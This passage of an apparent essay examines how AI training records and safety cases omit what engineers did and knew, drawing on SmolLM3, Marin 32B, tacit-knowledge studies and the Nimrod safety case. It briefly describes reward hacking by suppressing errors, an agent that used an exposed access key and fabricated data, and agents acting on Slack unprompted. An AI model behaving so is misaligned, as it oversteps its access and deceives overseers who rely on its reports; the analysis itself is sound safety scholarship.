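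Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the July post announcing the model, offered readers "the engineering story" behind it but did not mention the restart, which the company disclosed in the playbook in October. The omission doesn't harm someone who only wants to use the model, because the engineers started again with the bug fixed. But it matters to readers who treat a smooth loss curve as evidence that training went well, because the bug is a reason to trust such curves less.

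The two documents also give different values for a setting that helps the model handle long texts. For the same stage of training, the July post gives 1.5 million and the playbook gives 2 million. Either at least one figure is wrong or they describe different runs. The discrepancy is harmless, and nothing suggests that anyone meant to mislead. Still, Hugging Face published both documents voluntarily and in unusual detail, so most system cards probably contain errors of this size too.

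### One episode in three accounts

Marin has described the worst weeks of its 32B run three times. An engineer began an informal log in June 2025, during the trouble. The team later published a technical retrospective, and in December it wrote an account for a wider audience, Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). The accounts differ in the details, but in all three the loss kept spiking and several repairs failed. The spikes stopped after the engineers added QK-Norm, a component that keeps certain values inside the model from growing too large.

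| | Informal log (Marin) | Technical retrospective (Marin) | Google Open Source Blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the trouble | Outsiders criticised the spikes about a month before the log began | More spikes than in earlier models; first repair at step 56,400 | Around step 70,000 |
| Effect of the first repairs | No large difference | Softened the spikes but did not remove them | None |
| Protective filter switched off by accident | Not mentioned | Off for a few thousand steps, which may have made things worse | Not mentioned |
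| Why the team had not used QK-Norm | "too proud, too foolish to try" | "Some hubris" after smooth trials with other models | Not discussed |
| Cause of the spikes | Unknown | The design of the model's attention mechanism | The model needed "architectural support" |
| Recovery after adding QK-Norm | About 6.5 billion tokens | About 10 billion tokens | About 10 billion tokens |

The team described the cause with more certainty in each successive account. In the log, the engineer wrote "I dunno why" about the spike that did the lasting damage. By the time of the retrospective, the team had concluded that the instability came from the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates each word to the others. This was sensible because the other repairs had failed and other laboratories had reported good results with QK-Norm. But the engineers also lowered the learning rate and raised it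 again over 1,000 steps when they switched to QK-Norm, so the switch was not the only change. The team also acknowledged in the retrospective that Meta's Llama 3 team apparently trained much larger models without QK-Norm. The blog post includes none of these doubts.

Marin was open about its work. Its blog post is short and appeared on its chip supplier's website, but it directs readers to the retrospective for every detail. The team even listed a failed rescue attempt, which it called "necromancy", among the training phases on the model's download page.

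The filter is the most important detail in the table for judging risk. It was supposed to limit unusually large adjustments, but the team switched it off by mistake at around step 74,000, shortly before the worst of the trouble. The retrospective is the only account that mentions this. If the filter had been a safety monitor, a document could have truthfully stated that the developer installed it at step 72,000, and a reader would have assumed that it stayed on.

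The informal log isn't fully reliable either. It doesn't mention the filter, which the team may not have noticed at the time, and the engineer wrote it to entertain as well as inform. Someone reconstructing the episode would want the log for what the engineers thought while they were working and the retrospective for what they found out later.

### Graders, environments and the choice of checkpoint

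Public records of reinforcement learning are much less detailed than those of the earlier stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents six models from a university in Abu Dhabi, is among the most detailed. The team released 380 checkpoints and the logs of 58 training runs. It trained separate versions of the largest model in five areas, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. The training environments included sandboxes and conversations with simulated users.

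The training recipes show some of the work that depended on how training went. When the engineers applied their maths training to the smallest model, its answers lost almost all their variety, so the engineers alternated between maths and coding. Training on long tasks made the small models prone to repeating themselves, and the team added a stage to correct this. Even this release's timeline of the six models leaves out the time between stages, when the team prepared data, ran trials and waited for computers.

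Developers rarely publish the repairs they make to individual environments. Suppose the task in one environment is to fix a program, and the tests accept only one particular error message. Correct fixes with a different message score zero. An engineer loosens the tests, and a week later the model starts passing by suppressing errors altogether. She tightens the tests again and discards that week's attempts. Her changes affect what the model learns, yet the system card may report only the number of environments. A reader worried about reward hacking would want to know how long the loose tests were in use and whether training had already rewarded the model for suppressing errors.

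By talking to their model, Hugging Face's engineers found a fault that test scores had not revealed. Their data-processing code had deleted from the training text every system message, the instructions that tell a model how to behave in a conversation. Many of the planned tests did not exist when training began because the team was in a hurry. One became available only days before release.

At the end, someone has to decide which version to publish. Marin trained its 32B model through the final stage twice from the same checkpoint and discarded the first attempt. The official token count excludes that attempt, which used more than a trillion tokens, about a sixth as many as went into the finished model. Hugging Face made the released version of SmolLM3 by merging checkpoints after training. Training to improve the model's reasoning had damaged its ability to handle long documents, so the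 engineers averaged several late checkpoints and combined that average with an earlier checkpoint that still had the ability, giving them weights of 90% and 10%.

A safety test on any one ingredient would be weak evidence about a blend of this kind. The developer has to test the final blend and state in the document which version each result came from. *K2-Horizon*, for example, reports in a small note on its first page that two of the scores for two of the models come from later checkpoints than the rest.

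### Studies of the people who do the work

Engineers' own accounts have a weakness, because engineers choose what to tell. The *Playbook* says that published reports show only what worked, then explains its own preference for "an organized story" over a list of everything the team did. Sociologists and other researchers have tried to get around this by watching the work or interviewing people about it.

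Samir Passi and Phoebe Sengers based *Making data science systems work* (2020) on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. They found that the team and its business colleagues kept renegotiating what their system should do and how to tell whether it worked. Each technical problem they solved slightly changed the standard they judged the system by. If that is typical, a claim that a system "meets its requirements" is hard to interpret unless the reader knows when the team settled the requirements and what it had already seen.

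Florian Jaton spent more than two years in an academic image-processing laboratory and described it in *The Constitution of Algorithms* (2021). One group there wanted software that could pick out the parts of a photograph that people notice. Before the researchers could judge whether a program was right, they had to build a set of photographs with the correct answers marked, which meant deciding which photographs to include and whose markings to accept. Jaton concluded that these sets of answers do much to shape algorithms. A grader in reinforcement learning has a similar role because it defines success for the model.

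Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and several African countries for a 2021 paper. They found that 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", a problem with data that goes unnoticed early on and causes compounding damage later. The paper's title comes from an interviewee's remark that everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work. People get much more credit for new models than for careful data collection and labelling. The researchers also counted poor documentation among the causes of the cascades.

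None of these studies took place inside a frontier developer, and all concern older, mostly smaller systems. The interviewees also worked in areas such as health and conservation, where data are scarce and messy, so the 92% would not apply to a company training on most of the web. The three studies are better evidence of what kinds of work documents leave out than of how often this happens at a frontier developer.

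### Plans and records

Two older studies offer reasons, other than carelessness, why competent people so often depart from their plans and keep incomplete records.

*Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) reports a study in which Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in California, filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system for the first time. The designers had given the machine a plan for each copying job, and it treated whatever users did as steps in that plan. But it could detect only a few of their actions, such as opening a cover or pressing a button. Users sometimes misunderstood an instruction but still took an action that matched the plan. The machine then moved on to the next instruction, and they discovered only later that they had gone wrong.

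Suchman argued that plans are resources for action but do not determine it. Her example was a canoeist who studies a set of rapids from above and decides to keep left, pass between two rocks and then cut across. Once in the water, the canoeist has to respond to the current, but the plan still helps by putting the canoe in a good starting position. Marin's engineers worked in much the same way. They began with a recipe that had succeeded on a smaller model, measured everything they could, and changed the plan when the loss started to spike.

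The psychologists Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon objected in 1993 that a planner can take in new information and revise its plan as it goes, so acting on a plan is compatible with responding to circumstances. They have a point, and the rule in *OPEN-1B* is an example of a plan that allowed for trouble and dealt with it. But part of Suchman's argument still applies to safety cases, because a test plan is good evidence of what engineers intended to do, and readers need other evidence to find out what they did.

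In the 1960s, Harold Garfinkel and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles wanted to know how the university's psychiatric outpatient clinic chose which applicants to treat. Two graduate students went through 1,582 case folders to find out, but much of the information they needed was missing. In a chapter of *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) written with Egon Bittner, Garfinkel argued that there were "good" organisational reasons for these "bad" records.

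One reason was that staff had to spend time recording details that some unknown researcher might want years later. They also wrote for colleagues who already knew the clinic and often the patient, so a brief note was enough. Above all, the clinic needed a folder to show, if anyone ever challenged it, that it had treated the patient properly. A record that served this purpose could still lack much of what a researcher needed. Garfinkel did not expect instructions to keep better records to change much, because the clinic worked well with the records it had.

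The OPT-175B logbook fits this description. "We need to swap out 68" is enough for the next engineer on duty, who knows what 68 is and why it has to be replaced. Garfinkel's third reason applies more to documents that a regulator or a court may read. An engineer who expects a hostile reader might write "restarted after anomaly" rather than admit that she switched off a filter by mistake. Marin's engineers admitted that mistake and published their embarrassment about QK-Norm, but they worked on an open research project and had little to fear from being candid.

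### When AI agents do the work

So far, the people who did the work have known about it, even when they didn't write it down, but this is becoming less true as AI writes more of the code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure is Anthropic's own, and it measures code rather than decisions. An engineer who tells Claude exactly what to write and checks every line is still in charge of the work, but one who accepts a long change after reading a summary knows much less about it.

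According to Mint, OpenAI said that its experimental training processes have become increasingly automated, and that its agents sometimes message colleagues on Slack, without explicit instructions, to get bugs fixed. This may save OpenAI a lot of trouble, but it also means that a repair can begin without a person deciding that it's needed.

When a human engineer fixes a broken grader, someone writing a safety case can ask that engineer what went wrong, and may get details that never reached the log. If an agent fixed the grader overnight, the engineer responsible may not know that it was ever broken. The writer would then state in good faith that the grader worked throughout training. The agent's transcript probably records what happened, but someone would have to suspect a problem before checking it.

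The photocopier Suchman studied could detect only a few of its users' actions, and it operated as if the rest were going well. An engineer who supervises a dozen agents through their status messages is in a similar position.

The messages may also be false. OpenAI described an agent that used an exposed access key to fetch historical data during training and, when the retrieval failed, made the data up. Most engineers would know that this is fraud, but a model may do it because training has rewarded finished tasks, and the made-up data can look exactly like the result of a successful retrieval. If such an agent made up test results for a safety case, an honest author would unknowingly report them as real.

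Agents may also find it harder to learn what their human colleagues know. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that when staff connect ChatGPT to Slack, people really dislike it when a colleague's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with a task they would happily do for the colleague (quoted in Willison, 2026). Engineers pass on a lot of practical knowledge through such favours, for example why a certain machine keeps failing or which test nobody trusts. An agent that gets less of this help will make more of its repairs without that knowledge.

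## Can engineers write down everything they know?

An engineer who knows why a certain machine keeps failing can quickly write down the reason, but some knowledge is much harder to write down. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, called such knowledge tacit. One of his examples in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) is cycling. A rider who starts to fall to the left steers left, and how sharply they need to turn depends on their speed. For a given tilt, a bicycle going twice as fast needs a curve only a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off. Polanyi later summed up the idea in the remark that "we can know more than we can tell".

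Harry Collins, a British sociologist known for his studies of physicists, used the term more broadly in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000). He later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but haven't, because of their relationship to those who lack it. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realise that anyone else needs it. An engineer might never tell someone writing a safety case that the network scanner returns an empty list when overloaded, because everyone on her team already knows, but she would explain it if asked the right question.

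Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like a cyclist's balance. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. To ride in traffic, for example, a cyclist also has to know what drivers in that city expect of cyclists, and keep up as those expectations change. Engineers who share an office similarly learn which odd results would lead their colleagues to rerun a test and which they would accept.

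### The TEA laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how British physicists learned to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the device, called the TEA laser, in early 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. It was neither large nor expensive, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them.

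Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone. Several had tried, using preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. It was no use asking someone who knew all about the laser but had never built one. Interviewees described two such attempts, and both failed.

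Some of the missing knowledge was secret. Competing laboratories rarely turned visitors away, but some scientists answered questions without volunteering anything. One said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A safety case can also contain only true statements and still omit something serious.

Complete honesty would not have been enough, because the laboratories with working lasers didn't know which details mattered. One laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which physicists then thought insignificant. They also overestimated how precisely the electrodes had to be shaped. The laboratory that supplied the design provided equations for the shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which one laboratory found impossibly difficult. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape and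 an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought that collaboration could have saved about six months and £2,000.

He did not claim that nobody could ever build the laser from published sources. He also admitted that he had picked a field where missing knowledge would be unusually easy to see, so the study is a poor guide to how much is missing elsewhere. The instructions also improved, with a later article including scale drawings, part numbers and directions for making a special cutting tool. An American team that decided to follow it began by phoning the authors to check that the tolerances were right.

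### The quality factor of sapphire

A material's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, its vibration falls to about 37% of its starting size after Q/(πf) seconds. Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had claimed for about 20 years to have measured Qs of up to 400 million in sapphire. At that Q, the vibration of a small crystal vibrating 40,000 times a second would take about 53 minutes to fall that far. Until 1999, no Western team had measured a Q above roughly 50 million, at which the same fall would take less than seven minutes. The difference mattered to physicists choosing a material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors.

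To measure Q, experimenters hang the crystal from a thread in a vacuum, set it vibrating and watch the vibration fade. The thread, the clamp and the remaining air all absorb some of the energy. These losses add up:

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(everything else).

If the crystal's true Q is 400 million and the measured Q is 50 million, the apparatus is absorbing seven times as much energy as the crystal. Clumsy work therefore lowers the reading, and a falsely high reading is hard to get by accident.

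Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not get a high reading on either visit. Checkhov returned the next summer, and after another week of work they measured a Q above 100 million, the first in the West. They got a similar result with American-grown sapphire, which disproved the suspicion that only Russian crystals were good enough. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russians present.

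Much of what Checkhov taught them would have fitted into a paragraph. He hung the crystals from very short threads, which were less likely to vibrate along with the crystal. He also used a weaker vacuum for exploratory runs, which halved the pumping time and allowed more attempts. Neither side had realised that these things needed explaining.

Braginsky and his colleagues had written that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but they could not specify how much to use. Too much grease made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. One Glasgow physicist told Collins that he could judge the amount by looking at the band of grease on the crystal. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow team found that this worked with only some people's skin, and recorded in the laboratory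 notebook whose grease they had used.

The study is better evidence that scientists leave out a great deal without noticing than that they could never have written it down. A laboratory with a sensitive enough balance might have weighed the right amount of grease and stated it. Personal contact also wasn't the only route to a high Q, since an Australian group briefly reported its own replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire.

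### Nuclear weapons design

Weapons designers have far more money for documentation than the laser builders had, but MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that much of the skill is in people, so the world could partly lose it. If governments stopped designing and making these weapons for two generations, later engineers would have to reinvent them rather than simply copy the old designs.

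The article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but these left out some of the physics. They considered a prediction pretty good if the measured explosive yield came within 25% of it. They made up for the programs' faults with judgement developed over years of comparing simulations with tests. A newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook and found he couldn't, because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

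Designers also had to decide whether small defects mattered. In the late 1980s, each weapon system brought staff at the Livermore laboratory in California 150 to 200 requests a month about parts with a nick or a scratch. Engineers face a similar question when they decide whether a scanner failure is worth disclosing in a safety case.

The interviewees had a reason to stress judgement that only testing could teach, because governments were under pressure to stop nuclear tests. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, Livermore argued that without tests nobody could be sure ageing weapons were reliable. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer at the laboratory, disagreed publicly, writing in a report for Congress that experienced designers could vouch for the weapons by using their judgement and having the weapons remanufactured. Kidder had no interest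 in defending the tests, yet he relied on the designers' judgement even more than his employer did, which makes the interviewees' account easier to believe.

### The rule regress

There is also a philosophical argument that no document can be complete, which comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's work on following rules. It applies even if the author has unlimited time and nothing to hide:

1. An instruction guides a reader only if the reader interprets it correctly.
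2. A text that explains how to interpret the instruction is a further instruction.
3. The reader therefore has to interpret the explanation too, and any explanation of the explanation.
4. Every document is finite, so its explanations must either stop somewhere or go round in a circle.
5. No document can therefore settle by itself what its reader will do.

Suppose an engineer writes an instruction to stop a training run if the loss spikes. A colleague asks what counts as a spike, and the engineer adds that it is a rise of more than 10%. Another colleague asks whether that means 10% above the previous step or above the average of the last hundred steps, and whether a rise just after a restart counts. The engineer can answer these questions, but each answer may raise others.

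The Russians' work on sapphire is a real example. Their book contained an accurate diagram of a crystal hanging from a very short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a schematic in which the thread's length meant nothing. A caption could have prevented this particular misunderstanding, but its author would have had to anticipate it.

In his laser paper, Collins illustrates this with school algebra. A pupil can learn in a week to move terms from one side of an equation to the other, but must already know that an x in chalk is the same as an x in ballpoint, and that a capital X may be something else. Anyone who tried to write out all such rules would end up listing every past use of x, which would not help a reader interpret the next one.

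The rule for skipping steps in the *OPEN-1B* training run was exact enough for software to apply without interpretation, so it needed no further rule to explain it. But the engineers still had to choose its limit, and anyone who reuses the rule for a larger model will have to choose again.

### Can a trained reader stop the regress?

People follow written instructions successfully every day, so something must stop the regress, and the obvious answer is training. A cook doesn't need a definition of "simmer", and Wittgenstein held that someone can grasp a rule without interpreting it. If he was right, the first premise is false for trained readers. A weaker form of the conclusion still holds, because the text and the training together determine what the reader does. Whether a document contains enough therefore depends on who is reading it.

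Laboratories that already had relevant experience tended to need fewer visits to learn to build the TEA laser. In the 1960s, Livermore asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* says the laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists could give a small country a credible weapon. They produced a design, but nobody built it, so the experiment shows much less about the skills needed to build a bomb than about those needed to design one.

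But this reply becomes empty if we say that every reader who fails was not trained enough, because then any document, however bad, is sufficient for the right reader. We have to specify the reader's training before finding out who succeeds. If we specify a professional physicist, for example, the published papers on the TEA laser were not sufficient for the ones Collins interviewed.

An engineer writing a safety case should therefore decide who its readers are and test it on one of them. Rereading it herself won't help much, because she fills the gaps from her own training without noticing, and a colleague from the same team may do the same.

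### The bread machine

If a machine can do a baker's work, somebody has apparently made the baker's skill explicit. The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi claimed in *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995) that this had happened at Matsushita, a Japanese electronics company. In the 1980s its engineers were developing a home bread machine, but it made poor bread. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The engineers put ribs inside the machine to produce a similar movement, and the bread improved.

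Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested the claim by making bread with and without a machine and comparing what people had to do. They found that the machine copies only the mechanical side of a few of the baker's actions, and that its success otherwise depends on what people do around it. For example, its owner has to choose suitable flour, notice when the dough hasn't risen and decide whether the loaf is fit to serve, all of which a master baker does without help.

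Collins and Ribeiro have the better argument about the baker's skill as a whole, but Nonaka and Takeuchi are right that Tanaka learned something useful and put it into words. The way the baker twisted the dough was relational tacit knowledge, which he could perhaps have described if anyone had known to ask. Similarly, engineers can write a rule for an alert that pauses a training run when it seems faulty, but someone still has to decide whether the run was really at fault and whether it is safe to continue.

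### Do communities have knowledge of their own?

The philosopher Stephen Turner doubts that collective tacit knowledge exists. In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), he asked how every member of a community could acquire the same hidden knowledge. Learners can't copy it directly, because they see only what other people do. Each learner forms habits from their own experience and adjusts them when others object. Two people may therefore behave alike because of different habits, so their behaviour doesn't prove that they share any hidden knowledge.

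Defenders of collective knowledge reply that no individual controls what counts as correct English or good manners, and that someone who loses touch with the community falls behind. Turner can explain this too, because a person who is alone receives no corrections. His account assumes less, and the engineering examples so far require nothing more. Collins himself thought that the Glasgow and Moscow teams already shared the general language of science, so that what passed between them was more ordinary knowledge.

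Turner's objection is of practical use even to people who reject it. Two engineers may agree about every loss curve for two years while relying on different signs, then disagree about the first curve on which those signs conflict. A safety case that refers to "the team's judgement" hides this possibility. The developer could check for such differences by asking both engineers to judge the same curves separately.

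### What a reader needs to judge a risk

Most of the people in these studies wanted to repeat what others had already done. Readers of a safety case usually have the easier task of deciding whether a risk is acceptable. A physicist at the laboratory that invented the TEA laser told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Such an article could still satisfy a regulator, who doesn't need to build the laser.

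Readers can even assess a skill that nobody can describe. For example, an engineer might halt training runs because the curves look wrong to her, without being able to say why. Her employer could show her curves from 100 old runs, 50 of which had known faults, without telling her which ones. If she picked out 46 of the 50 faulty runs and raised three false alarms, a reader would know roughly how far to trust her, at least on similar runs, without knowing how she does it.

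Collins similarly proposed that experimental scientists report how long a result had taken them, how many runs they had tried and how many a new sample still required. Readers can see from a few numbers like these how easy it is to get the experiment wrong. Such numbers would also help people trying to replicate machine-learning papers, who often don't know whether a failure is their own fault.

But some risks are hard to judge without the skills of the people who did the work. Before they met Checkhov, the Glasgow physicists might get the same Q several times in a morning and be tempted to accept it. Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed such a result. Readers of the notebook would have seen consistent readings, which are normally a good sign. They would have needed experience with these experiments to suspect they were all too low.

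Poor technique lowers a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities, just as it lowers the measured Q (quality factor) of a crystal. The physicists measuring Q were hoping for a high number, so they had a strong motive to find the fault. A developer that wants to release a model has less motive to look for one, because it is hoping for a low score.

In the example of Model M, an experienced tester reading the transcripts might notice that the model kept giving up after an empty network scan, and suspect the scanner before she could say what was wrong. Testers at AI companies have similarly sensed a fault in a model that their measurements missed. A regulator without such a tester could check every step of the developer's calculation and still not know whether the failures were genuine.

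## Does writing a safety case make a system safer?

A safety case that describes the engineering poorly may still make a system safer if writing it leads someone to find and remove a danger. It may also do harm if people trust the document and stop looking for dangers. Critics who stress this harm usually start with XV230, the Nimrod aircraft that caught fire eighteen months after its safety case was completed.

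### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, XV230 refuelled in mid-air and set off on a surveillance mission. Eleven minutes after refuelling, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew received warnings of smoke and of a fire in the bomb bay. Within a minute the fire had broken through the pressurised hull. The crew put on oxygen masks, sent a mayday call and turned towards Kandahar, but a Harrier pilot flying above them soon reported that the aircraft had exploded. All 14 people on board died.

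Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and caught fire on a duct that was at about 400°C. The crew could not reach that part of the fuselage, and it had no automatic extinguishers. Engineers had created the danger in three stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, connected a cooling system to it in about 1979, and made the mid-air refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine how the aircraft had come to be considered safe. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the flaws. Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry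 of Defence team that managed the Nimrod carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Some hazards were both, including Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

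The ministry's team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project, then had to settle the open hazards itself. It classed H73 as "Tolerable". The officer who led the team later told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft "improbable", Army Technology reported.

Haddon-Cave criticised both the ministry's team and QinetiQ for not reading the reports properly, so a careful reader would probably have seen that much of the work was unfinished. The worst omission was in what BAE's staff told people at the meetings. The engineers who looked after the aircraft every day at its base, RAF Kinloss, might also have helped, but nobody had involved them, and very few knew that the safety case existed.

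Most people who worked on the Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This record was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 15 years old, and the RAF had been using the aircraft more heavily since the late 1990s, so the earlier flights were no guide to the risk of a fire caused by an overflow. Even if the fleet had refuelled in mid-air 3,000 times without a fire (an invented figure), the 3/n approximation would still allow a risk of up to one fire in every 1,000 refuellings.

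The Nimrod's safety record was also imperfect. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to regard the leaks as normal. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

He also put much of the blame on the ministry. Spending cuts and repeated reorganisations after a 1998 defence review had distracted its staff from safety, and delays to the Nimrod's replacement kept XV230 flying when it would probably have been scrapped. A different kind of safety assessment by the same people under the same pressures might have failed too. Still, his claim that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident is believable, since H73 was already on the list and someone only had to assess it properly.

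### What Haddon-Cave recommended

Haddon-Cave wanted to improve safety cases rather than abolish them. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, he called them "invaluable" if people use them properly. But he said military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security.

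His review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. Each type of aircraft would have a single concise case, kept up to date throughout its life and backed by one register of risks. The armed forces or their regulator would write it, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The case would only have to provide "reasonable confirmation" that risks were as low as reasonably practicable, whereas the old definition required a "compelling, comprehensive and valid case" for safety.

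Bringing the work in-house would have fixed some of the faults, such as relying on consultants who had never seen the aircraft. It would not have been enough by itself, because the ministry's own team made the final mistake about H73.

The ministry could also have learned most of these lessons earlier. Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, later investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Haddon-Cave points out that witnesses in that investigation complained about safety cases written by outside consultants to satisfy the rules, and about auditors who tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what happened on the ground. Cullen began publishing his findings in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod's safety case started. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, now includes the Nimrod shortcomings in an appendix to its guide for inspectors. This may help, but the Nimrod team's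 failure to learn from the railways shows that publishing a warning can achieve little.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks that writing a safety case makes mistakes more likely. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and interpret doubtful results favourably. If they set out to show that the same system was dangerous, they would look for different evidence and might read the same results differently. She prefers hazard analysis, in which engineers look for ways the system could cause harm.

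Even honest engineers can introduce the bias by checking only the results they don't like. Suppose the engineers testing Model M carefully checked its two successful break-ins and were right to discard them, but did not check the 20 attempts with the faulty scanner because they expected the model to fail.

Haddon-Cave had similarly complained that safety cases tended to be self-fulfilling prophecies, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes how closely Leveson's criticisms match his. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes this on the Nimrod, where the task was to find old design documents that demonstrated safety rather than look for gaps. Haddon-Cave's new definition doesn't entirely solve the problem, because someone asked for "reasonable confirmation" still has a reason to look for confirming evidence.

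Leveson has also suggested that the regulator can pick up the developer's way of thinking. Andrew Rae, an Australian safety researcher, explained this suggestion in *NYTimes*, a 2014 thread on the System Safety Mailing List. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs didn't suffer badly from the same bias. The fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 have since made the approval system for civil aircraft look less reassuring. In another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one participant wrote that some companies present the same evidence about the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases. The participant saw no systematic bias in how assessors treat that evidence.

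This is useful testimony from someone who knows the assessors, but it compares two systems in which developers argue for their own products, so it would not reveal any bias the two share. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that the risk is real but disagree with Leveson about whether the format can be fixed.

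### Probative blindness

A safety activity may also be unable to reveal a danger, even if the people doing it are open-minded. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance when none is warranted. They identify examples in past accidents and think it also happens in everyday safety work.

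Bayes' rule shows what goes wrong. Suppose a reviewer either passes a system or rejects it. After a pass, the odds that the system is safe should be:

new odds = old odds × P(pass if safe) / P(pass if dangerous).

Suppose a manager is 80% confident that a system is safe, and a reviewer passes 98% of safe systems. If the reviewer also passes 95% of dangerous ones, a pass should raise the manager's confidence only to about 80.5%. If the reviewer passes 30% of dangerous ones, the manager's confidence should rise to about 93%. A manager who mistakes the lenient reviewer for the strict one will put the chance of danger at about 7% when it is closer to 20%.

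QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod work is an extreme case. The company's representatives had not read the reports, so they would presumably have approved them whatever they contained. The approval therefore gave the ministry no reason to be more confident, although the ministry had hired an independent adviser for that purpose.

Unlike confirmation bias, probative blindness does not depend on what anyone hopes to find. If Model M's scanner does not work, a tester who badly wants the model to break in will see the same failures as one who wants it to fail. One weakness of Rae and Alexander's historical examples is that after an accident it is easy to find an inspection that missed the cause, but the same kind of inspection may have prevented other accidents without anyone noticing. It is better to ask before a test what result would make the developer delay a release. If nobody can describe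 one, they are unlikely to learn much from the test.

### Safety work and the safety of work

People may continue an uninformative activity because it serves another purpose. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes safety work, meaning activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from the safety of work, meaning the prevention of injury. An organisation can easily show that it held a safety meeting or wrote a risk assessment. It is much harder to show that these activities prevented injuries, so people tend to treat evidence of safety work as evidence that the work is safe.

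Their model divides safety work into four kinds. The examples in the table are illustrations, not findings about any company.

| Kind | Purpose | Example at an airline | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Expresses the organisation's commitment to safety | Managers open meetings with a talk about safety | The chief executive tells staff that safety comes first |
| Demonstrated | Shows outsiders or senior managers that the organisation is safe | An audit report for the regulator | A safety case for a new model |
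| Administrative | Creates and maintains rules and procedures | A form for reporting fuel leaks | A rule that every training run needs a safety review |
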